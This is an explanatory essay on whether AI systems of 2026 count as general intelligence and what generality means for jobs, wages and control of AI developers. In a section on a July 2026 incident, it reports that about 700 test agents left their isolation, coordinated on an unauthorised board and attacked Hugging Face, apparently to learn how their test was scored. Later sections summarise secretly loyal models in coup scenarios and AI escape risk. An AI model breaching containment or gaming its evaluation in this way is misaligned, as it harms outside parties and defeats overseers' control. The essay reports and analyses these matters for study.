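Astra's results vary widely too. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because the tests differ in difficulty. Comparing the skills would require human scores on the same tests.

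### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a good test of whether a model can go beyond its training data, because the data can't contain their solutions. In autumn 2026, AI companies announced solutions to several famous unsolved problems, including some of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system has proved that it can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had the system try all six unsolved Millennium problems without expecting it to solve any. Up to 10,000 agents worked at the same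 time for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

It is unclear how new this problem was to the model. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before it was public, but the company cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models.

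A later release is better evidence of breadth within mathematics. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. A single agent working from a single prompt produced nearly all of them. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results for roughly one problem in eleven.

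Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The amount of checking differs from one result to another:

| Result | Announced | Checking by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean version exists, but it does not match the written paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Many have Lean versions, others do not |
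| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Model's output released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | 1,147-page proof withheld while five physicists consider it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities |

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The Yang–Mills claim is much harder to assess because people outside the committee cannot read the proof.

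The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the spacing of prime numbers can stray from its average pattern. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A Lean check can mislead if the code proves an easier statement than the intended one, or if the checking software has a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) report that the Lean and Mathlib communities addressed both risks. The communities confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already defined it, and they ran several independently written checkers. Andrew Sutherland at MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

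menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that some of Sutherland's full re-checks were still running on 22 November. On that day the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody has read the whole proof, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes mathematicians as divided over what such a proof is worth. That dispute is mostly about understanding. On whether the theorem is true, the checks are strong evidence.

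The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but did not say which version he used. Together, the autumn's results make it hard to maintain that models only recombine answers they have seen. But the results are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and a system could excel there while being poor at running a school or nursing a patient.

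### Reliability on long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The model may take much more or less time than a person.

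METR's published time horizons rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In November 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. On a curve through these two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

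METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it currently has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling problem that had inflated recent values, some by up to 20%. Unlike much office work, its tasks have clear goals and can mostly be scored automatically, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace someone for a day and a half. These measurements predate Astra.

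Today's systems are still weak on long tasks, but this weakness is shrinking quickly, and lists of things AI cannot do go out of date. In spring 2026 Todd wrote that leading models could not even finish a Pokémon game made for children. By the summer GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one. Todd's other examples included hiring and managing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it. These tasks are harder to test because they take days or weeks and involve other people.

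### Research without an answer key

A mathematician's agent can use the software Lean to check whether a proof is right. Most research has no such check, so the researcher has to decide which experiments would answer the question and whether the results are convincing.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting projects. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

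Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and both models are older than Astra. The original researchers may also have preferred work that resembled their own, although they were well placed to notice a superficial answer. Still, the agents' pattern of good engineering and poor research fits the other evidence. They could write and run code, which gives immediate feedback, but did worse when they had to judge for themselves what counted as a good answer.

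### Driving and other physical skills

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun as replying to Musk that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Developers have billions of hours of driving data but still have not achieved "level 5", driving without human help in all conditions.

Critics on X answered that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. The first reply is fair, since the teenager already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. But a 17-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has had only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because people also inherit useful abilities from evolution and developers may not train on all the data they hold. Still,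 it suggests that current methods need far more experience than people do to learn to drive.

The second reply shows that machines can drive well in many places, but driverless taxis run on narrow models, so it doesn't show that general AI can drive well.

Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether physical skills should count. A person who has been paralysed from birth can be an excellent lawyer, so general intelligence does not seem to require a skilful body. Morris and colleagues accordingly leave physical tasks out of their definition, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. But Wozniak's coffee test depends on physical skill, and a definition based on economically valuable work has to include the work of cooks, builders and nurses.

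### Does AI still need knowledge and a way to check?

In spring 2026, ARC Prize argued that models reason well only when their training has given them knowledge of the field and the task offers a way to check answers. Programming meets both conditions. If the argument is right, a model's reasoning is less general than it looks, because it depends on how the developer prepared the model.

The mathematical results don't weaken this argument, because the training data contains a huge amount of mathematics and Lean checks the answers. Nor does an example that Brockman gave Stratechery. As a deadline approached, OpenAI let a model spend about a month improving the design of its Jalapeño chip, and its engineers did not stop to study the changes. They could skip that step because they had built the design so that software could verify it.

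ARC's own games are a better challenge to the half about knowledge, because they require very little of it and Astra learnt nearly all of them with one harness. Practice on similar games may have helped, though. Brockman also says that some instructions OpenAI wrote to teach its models internal tasks now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better methods by itself. This suggests that Astra depends less on prepared knowledge, but it is an anecdote from the company that sells the model.

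The half about checking has held up better. ARC's games have clear winning states, so they provide the feedback that ARC Prize said models need. The rejected research projects provided no such feedback, and the agents failed at them. The clearest evidence against this half would be success in work that only experienced people can judge, such as a research project that its original authors accept.

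### The evidence against each definition

Aguilera Briones's verdicts on the definitions of AGI rested on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Results since then have changed the picture most for definitions based on test scores or on learning:

| What the definition measures | Evidence by late November 2026 | Does it count as AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes, if those tasks are broad enough |
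| Success in many environments | Scores on different tests rise together, but the formula sets no minimum | No verdict possible |
| Breadth and depth | Strong on many short cognitive tasks, much less evidence on long or open-ended ones | Not shown |
| Human mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues had listed no model newer than GPT-5 by August, and it scored zero for storing long-term memories | Not shown |
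| Efficiency at learning new skills | Astra usually needed fewer moves than people to learn short games, after an unknown amount of practice | Possibly, for short games only |
| Paid work | Reliability falls on long tasks, and robots cannot do most physical jobs | No |

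## Why does generality change the effects on society?

A narrow system mostly affects the work and risks connected with its own task. A general system could also take over the new jobs that automation creates and use its skills for purposes that nobody had listed or tested. Economists have modelled the effect on jobs in some detail, and an incident in July 2026 was an example of such an unlisted use. But workplace data shows much smaller changes than those in models of full automation, and narrow systems have already had large effects.

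### New tasks for people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. For example, a warehouse that installs robots needs fewer people to carry boxes, but it needs some people to repair the robots and plan their routes.

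In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour and workers' share of income. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) used industry data to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. It found that automation had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while fewer gains in labour demand had come from new tasks and productivity had grown more slowly. The machines of that period were narrow, so automation can outpace the creation of new tasks without any general AI.

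People usually get new tasks first because they can transfer what they already know. A warehouse worker can learn to restart a stuck robot in an afternoon, while engineers might need months to build a machine that does it. A general system that learnt new tasks as quickly as a person would remove this head start. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) notes that when the industrial revolution automated manual tasks, people moved up to work that needed intelligence. He explores a worst case, which he considers unlikely, where AI automates a wide range of cognitive tasks and displaced workers may find no higher-level work to move up to. He adds that people might make this worse by investing less in skills once they have to compete with machines.

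Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs are less new than they look because they combine tasks people already did. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, appeared only with those models. But it consists of deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If a machine can do every such small task, it can do any job that combines them.

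That conclusion assumes the tasks are easy to combine. As the METR results showed, a model that does short tasks reliably can still fail at a long one, so a new job could stay with people for some time even if machines can do each part of it.

Developers could also aim for systems that create work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) favour technology that gives people new tasks and makes new kinds of expertise valuable. The Hamilton Project, which published the paper, says anecdotal evidence suggests that much of the AI industry concentrates instead on automating tasks and building AGI.

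### When a general system is cheaper

An invented example shows how generality affects the cost of automation. Suppose a narrow system costs £200,000 to build for each task. A general system costs £3 million to build, plus £50,000 to adapt it to each task. The general system becomes cheaper when the number of tasks, *n*, exceeds:

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c - a} = \frac{3{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000 - 50{,}000} = 20$$

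Here *F* is the cost of building the general system, *c* is the cost of one narrow system, and *a* is the cost of adapting the general system to one task. For five tasks, narrow systems cost £1 million and the general system costs £3.25 million. At 20 tasks, both options cost £4 million. For 100 tasks, narrow systems cost £20 million and the general system costs £8 million.

The customer's calculation is different, because a developer can spread the building cost over many customers. If 1,000 firms shared the £3 million equally, each would pay £3,000. The general system would then be cheaper for a firm with only one task to automate.

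Generality affects new jobs by lowering the cost of automating one more task. Suppose a firm needs part-time work done for three years, at a cost of £120,000 in wages. Building a narrow system for £200,000 would cost more than the wages, so the firm hires a person. Adapting a general system for £50,000 would save the firm £70,000. Many small or temporary jobs may exist today partly because nobody can recover the cost of building a machine to do them.

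But the result depends on how reliable the general system is. If someone has to check its work at a cost of £30,000 a year, automating the job costs £140,000 over three years and no longer saves money. The example also excludes running costs, which can be high for models that reason at length.

### Wages in a race with automation

Korinek and Suh model how wages change as machines become able to do more tasks, and in some versions all of them. They assume that work consists of small, unchanging tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Computers improve steadily, so machines can do tasks that need more and more computing. People can do every task, and for tasks that machines can also do, one unit of capital (machines, buildings and so on) does as much as one unit of labour. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one limits total output, much as a restaurant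 with ten cooks and no waiters serves few meals.

Automation has two opposing effects in this model. It makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also pushes workers into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers them. With the settings of their simulation and a fixed amount of capital, their formula gives these wages:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|
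| 61% (the start) | 100 |
| 70% | 83 |
| 80% | 44 |
| 82% or more | 36 |

In the model, wages reach their lowest point while people are still essential for 18% of tasks. By then there are more workers than those tasks need, so some have to take work that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine would cost for the same work. That lowers pay for everyone, because the model treats all workers as interchangeable.

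In reality, investors would build more machines as automation made them more profitable. Extra capital makes the remaining human tasks scarcer by comparison, and so raises wages. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Tasks machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
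| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start growing again from about year nine |

In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though output eventually grows by 18% a year. The periods of five and 20 years come from a guess about AGI that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios illustrate how the model works and don't predict dates.

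In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough. Wages can also keep growing if a society chooses to keep enough jobs for humans, such as priests and judges, even when machines could replace them, because labour can then stay scarce.

In the model, a million narrow systems that together covered every task would lower wages as much as one machine that did everything. Generality matters because it could make the hardest and rarest tasks cheap to automate faster than investment can respond.

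### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages. Restrepo assumes that, with enough computing power, AGI can do all work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He discloses in the paper that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

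He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. In his model, machines eventually do all types of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work stays entirely with people because automating it would waste computing power.

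The change in how the economy values people is easiest to see with one kind of worker:

$$\text{before AGI: } Y = Q^{1-\alpha} L^{\alpha} \qquad \text{after AGI: } Y = A\,(Q + cL)$$

Y is output, Q is computing power and L is labour. The first formula is a simplified version of one in Autor's lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026), where α is the share of bottleneck tasks that people do. The second is a simplified version of Restrepo's, where *c* is the computing power needed to replace one worker and A is the output from one unit of computing power.

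Before AGI, computing power makes each worker more productive. If α is one half, four times as much computing power doubles the wage. After AGI, computing power and labour are added together, so the wage is A × *c* however much computing power there is.

Suppose a translator's hardest work takes 10 units of computing power an hour, and each unit produces £2 of output (again, the numbers are invented). The translator earns £20 an hour, because an employer who had to pay more would use a computer. A hundred translators do as much work as 1,000 units. If the economy also has 1,000 units of computing power, the translators receive half of all income. At 9,000 units they receive 10%, and at 99,000 units 1%, although their hourly wage is still £20. Most income would then go to whoever owns the computers, so living standards would depend heavily on ownership and taxes.

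Restrepo also proves that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would be wasting their labour, which competition prevents. The proof applies to workers as a group, so individual workers can still lose.

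Workers in Korinek and Suh's model have no such protection, probably because they start out working with machines that AGI makes more valuable elsewhere. A zone without AGI would have to pay much more to use those machines. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other limited resources, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of things like land and energy. The disagreement over whether AGI would make workers poorer therefore depends partly on how scarce these inputs become.

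In Restrepo's model, the path to AGI could be smooth or jagged. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, each breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. People whose work machines still can't do may then earn a large wage premium, which they lose as soon as machines can do the last of that work.

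In their published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes it possible to analyse its effects rigorously. But the definition assumes that machines can do all work, which no system of 2026 comes close to doing.

### Uses that nobody listed

Generality makes safety testing harder because testers can't check everything a general system might do. A chess program can only choose moves, so its makers can list what it might do wrong. A general system can combine its skills in ways that nobody thought of. Testing every pair of skills would take 45 tests for a system with ten skills and 499,500 for one with a thousand. Real tests cover a small sample of the possible uses, which may not include the most dangerous one.

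A system can be dangerous without being very general, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless car as less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but higher on efficacy, because the car acts directly on the physical world. A driving error can kill someone immediately, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 could affect the world only through people who read its answers. But the car's makers know to test it with pedestrians, at junctions and in rain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect general agents to cause two further problems. They may behave unexpectedly in situations nobody anticipated, and they may spread risks from one area to another.

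People can repurpose narrow systems for harm too. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program for designing medicines generated thousands of potentially toxic molecules in a few hours when researchers had it look for harmful ones. But the researchers chose this new purpose, and the program could still only design molecules.

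### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a large group of its own agents probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, while taking a test of their hacking skills.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test scored them, which METR thought mattered more to them than stealing the answers.

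OpenAI was testing for hacking, so the skill itself was no surprise. But the agents organised themselves to use it against a real company, for a purpose outside the test. That took several other abilities, including reasoning about the test and dividing up work. A program built to look for one kind of software flaw could not have tried to learn about its own score.

The incident is weaker evidence about the effects of generality alone, because the agents also had a lot of autonomy, there were many of them, and the barriers around them failed. A single chatbot with the same range of skills but no way to act could not have attacked anyone. Ordinary computer worms, which are very narrow programs, have also spread far beyond their intended targets. Generality probably helps explain why the agents pursued this purpose, while their autonomy, their numbers and the weak barriers explain how they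 could act on it.

### What has happened at work so far

US businesses are adopting AI steadily. Together, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. A firm counts as using AI whether one employee uses a chatbot or agents run half the business, so the share measures how widely AI has spread but gives little indication of how much work it does.

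Large companies are using agents more, but the share of businesses reporting an effect on profit has not yet grown. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not find widespread displacement, but they do find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give beginners. But exposed jobs, such as programming, differ from other jobs in many ways, and a fall in technology hiring for other reasons could explain part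 of the gap.

A large gain in one software task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of new software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to 0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64, or about 77% of what it was. The team can then release 30% more programs in the same period. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, which faster coding does not change.

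These results fit the part of Korinek and Suh's model where tasks depend on each other and people still do the slow ones. They don't show what would happen if a system could do the slow tasks too. The gap for young workers could be an early sign of the displacement effect, but none of these studies measures whether AI is also taking over newly created tasks. Measuring that would require data on new jobs, including how long people keep them before a machine takes over.

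### The large effects of narrow AI

Predicting protein structures shows how much good a narrow system can do. AlphaFold's developers have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists can look up instead of spending months on experiments. Carvalho notes that two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. Biologists got these predictions without having to wait for a general system, though one could perhaps have made them as well.

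Face recognition software only compares faces, but with enough cameras and photographs it can unlock phones, help police find suspects, and let a government follow people through a city. Individual mistakes can also be serious. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software wrongly matched his photograph with an image from a shop's camera.

Content-ranking systems choose which posts billions of people see. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a group of Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the sites and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment couldn't show what years of ranking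 do to a whole society, because everyone else kept the usual feed. Still, it showed that the ranking system affected how people spent their time, even though its task was narrow.

### Institutions as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that AI's economic effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the slower process of organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and trained workers for the new layout.

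They expect AI to bring the slowest change where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a narrow system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. It seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Experiences like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems, narrow or general, for a long time.

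Generality shortens some of these stages. With a general model, a company may not need to build a separate product for each task, so a new ability can reach users on the day of release. But a better model does not by itself change who is legally responsible for a wrong diagnosis or how a hospital organises its shifts. The adoption and software data fit this view well, since activity has risen much faster than results.

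The argument is weaker where AI can avoid existing institutions. A new firm has no old procedures to change, so it can organise itself around AI. General systems might also do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting procedures and retraining staff. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people would still need experience with the results before trusting them, and that in medicine this takes time even if the software is ready.

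Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents during development. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test inside OpenAI, so it did not depend on how quickly hospitals, banks or factories adopt new technology. The "normal technology" view may therefore be right about jobs for many years while some safety problems arrive much sooner.

### What depends on generality

One way to separate generality from other causes is to imagine replacing a general system with many narrow ones that do the same listed tasks equally well:

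| Effect | Would the narrow systems have it too? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over an existing task | Yes | Competence and cost |
| People lose their head start on new tasks | Only if developers could build each new system very quickly | Generality |
| Wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model | Yes, if together they covered nearly all tasks | Coverage and speed |
| Cameras identify people across a city | Yes | Scale |
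| A system causes immediate physical harm | Yes | Power to act |
| An agent uses a skill for a purpose nobody listed | Much less often | Generality and autonomy |
| The same flaw appears in many industries | Only if the systems share parts | Generality and scale |

If one model answers tax questions, screens job applicants and writes software, a single flaw can affect all three tasks, and a single repair can fix it in all of them. Using one model for so many purposes may also concentrate economic power in the company that controls it.

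A general system that is good at programming could build narrow systems cheaply, and a firm might prefer to use the narrow ones because they cost less to run and are easier to test. People would then lose their head start on new tasks even if every machine that replaced them was narrow.

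## Does it matter who builds general AI?

People who think it matters who builds general AI claim that the same system could affect society differently depending on the developer's aims, who can hold the developer to account, and who gets access. For example, a private company might rent the system to anyone who paid, while a defence ministry might reserve it for soldiers and intelligence officers.

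The builder of a general AI has more choices about how to use it than the builder of a narrow one. AlphaFold's developers could choose whether to share the protein structures it predicted, but they could not have used it to read private emails or run an election campaign. The owner of a general system could use it for both, and could also stop anyone else from using it.

### Four kinds of builder

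| Builder | Who decides | Who profits | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Executives and the board | Shareholders | Employees, customers, regulators and courts |
| National project | Political leaders | The state, and perhaps its citizens | Parliament, courts and voters, if they are free to and know enough |
| International consortium | Member governments, by vote | Members, in proportion to their shares | Members with enough votes to block a decision |
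| Many competing developers | Each developer for itself | The winners, and customers through lower prices | Customers, who can switch, and governments, which have to watch every developer |

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, consider it undemocratic for a few people at a few companies to decide whether to build something that would change everyone's lives. They argue that a board of directors cannot represent everyone affected, and that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, their financial interests will determine its agenda whatever its legal structure. OpenAI's board experienced this in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had a duty to the company's charitable mission rather than to investors, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back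 within five days. Lazar and Pascal want a publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones.

Selling shares to the public doesn't solve this problem. The newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Outsiders can now share in its profits, but people who own no shares have no vote.

Governments can still overrule a private company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes the order as blocking the release of the related Mythos model to foreigners, and reports that the government lifted it on 30 June.

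Some people want the state to go further and nationalise AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks it should not belong to a few very rich men. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and observes that every major communications technology has led to calls for political control. Under nationalisation, control of AI would depend on who controls the government instead of who controls the company. Voters in a democracy can remove a minister, but they may know very little about a secret military project.

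Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a company's aims can differ from a government's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A state-run developer would probably have had no right to refuse. But Anthropic had limited control over its customers. After a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained the use stayed within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

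An international consortium is the least familiar of the four. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a detailed plan for one. Its nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the system, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The US could block these but would need allies to pass them.

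The plan also includes physical safeguards in case the US tries to seize the project once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, every founder would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, and the model's parameters would be encrypted and divided among the founders. These safeguards work only if the smaller members are willing to use them against a much stronger ally. The note acknowledges that nine rich countries are unrepresentative of the world but argues that the choice may be the only feasible one.

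The plan has a precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that many countries set up to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat is weaker evidence that they could share AGI, because no member could have used telephone satellites to dominate the others.

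### When owners no longer need other people

OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's decision because the company could not do its research without them. Governments and owners have always depended on other people in this way. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Carvalho argues that AI could end this mutual dependence. Earlier machines replaced some workers, but the owner of a power loom still needed mechanics, clerks and salespeople to come to work. A general system could also do the clerks' work, and capable robots could do the mechanics' work. Owners would then have less reason to share wealth or power with people whose help they no longer needed. Carvalho includes this in his worst case, which he considers unlikely. The same reasoning may apply to a state and its citizens.

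*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the argument to a small group trying to seize power, and describes three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the loyalty could spread as other organisations adopted the model. A few people could also have sole use of AI systems much better at hacking, planning and weapons design than those their opponents had. A plotter with loyal AI systems would need to recruit far fewer people who might refuse or reveal the plot.

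Owning general AI can also give a company power without a coup. Carvalho expects AI companies to be able to raise prices once other firms depend on them, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose an accountancy firm pays its staff £500,000 a year, and replaces them with an AI system that costs £100,000 (invented numbers). Hiring and training new staff would cost an extra £200,000 in the first year. The developer could raise its price to almost £700,000 for that year before the firm would prefer to go back to people. A developer with few rivals could also threaten to cut off a company's access, or a whole country's.

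Both arguments depend on how hard the technology is to copy. If a rival offered an equally good system for £100,000, the accountancy firm would switch. Carvalho calls this the "no moat" scenario, and thought it more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025. He adds that power could still concentrate in the companies that sell applications, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than its equipment makers did. Recent evidence is mixed, since ARC Prize's results show DeepSeek's model scoring much closer to the leading models on the puzzles than on the games.

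The argument also depends on machines that can do physical work, and the robots of 2026 cannot replace soldiers or electricians. People maintain the data centres and power stations that any AI system runs on, so they could still refuse to help. These limits make a sudden takeover less likely today, but they are less reassuring about the future, because the argument concerns systems that could also do those jobs.

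### One leading project or several?

The number of developers matters if power could gather around the leading one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the US and its allies merged their general AI projects. Rival western companies would stop racing each other, which could leave more time for safety. Merging their computing power might also give the US a longer lead over China, which would make it easier to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying harder to steal the model.

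Supporters of a single project can also appeal to probability. Suppose each project had an independent 5% chance of building a system that escaped control with disastrous results. The chance that at least one of five projects did so would be:

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

In practice the risks wouldn't be independent, because developers use similar methods and learn from each other's mistakes. A single project would also have fewer outsiders able to spot its errors, so its risk might be higher than 5%.

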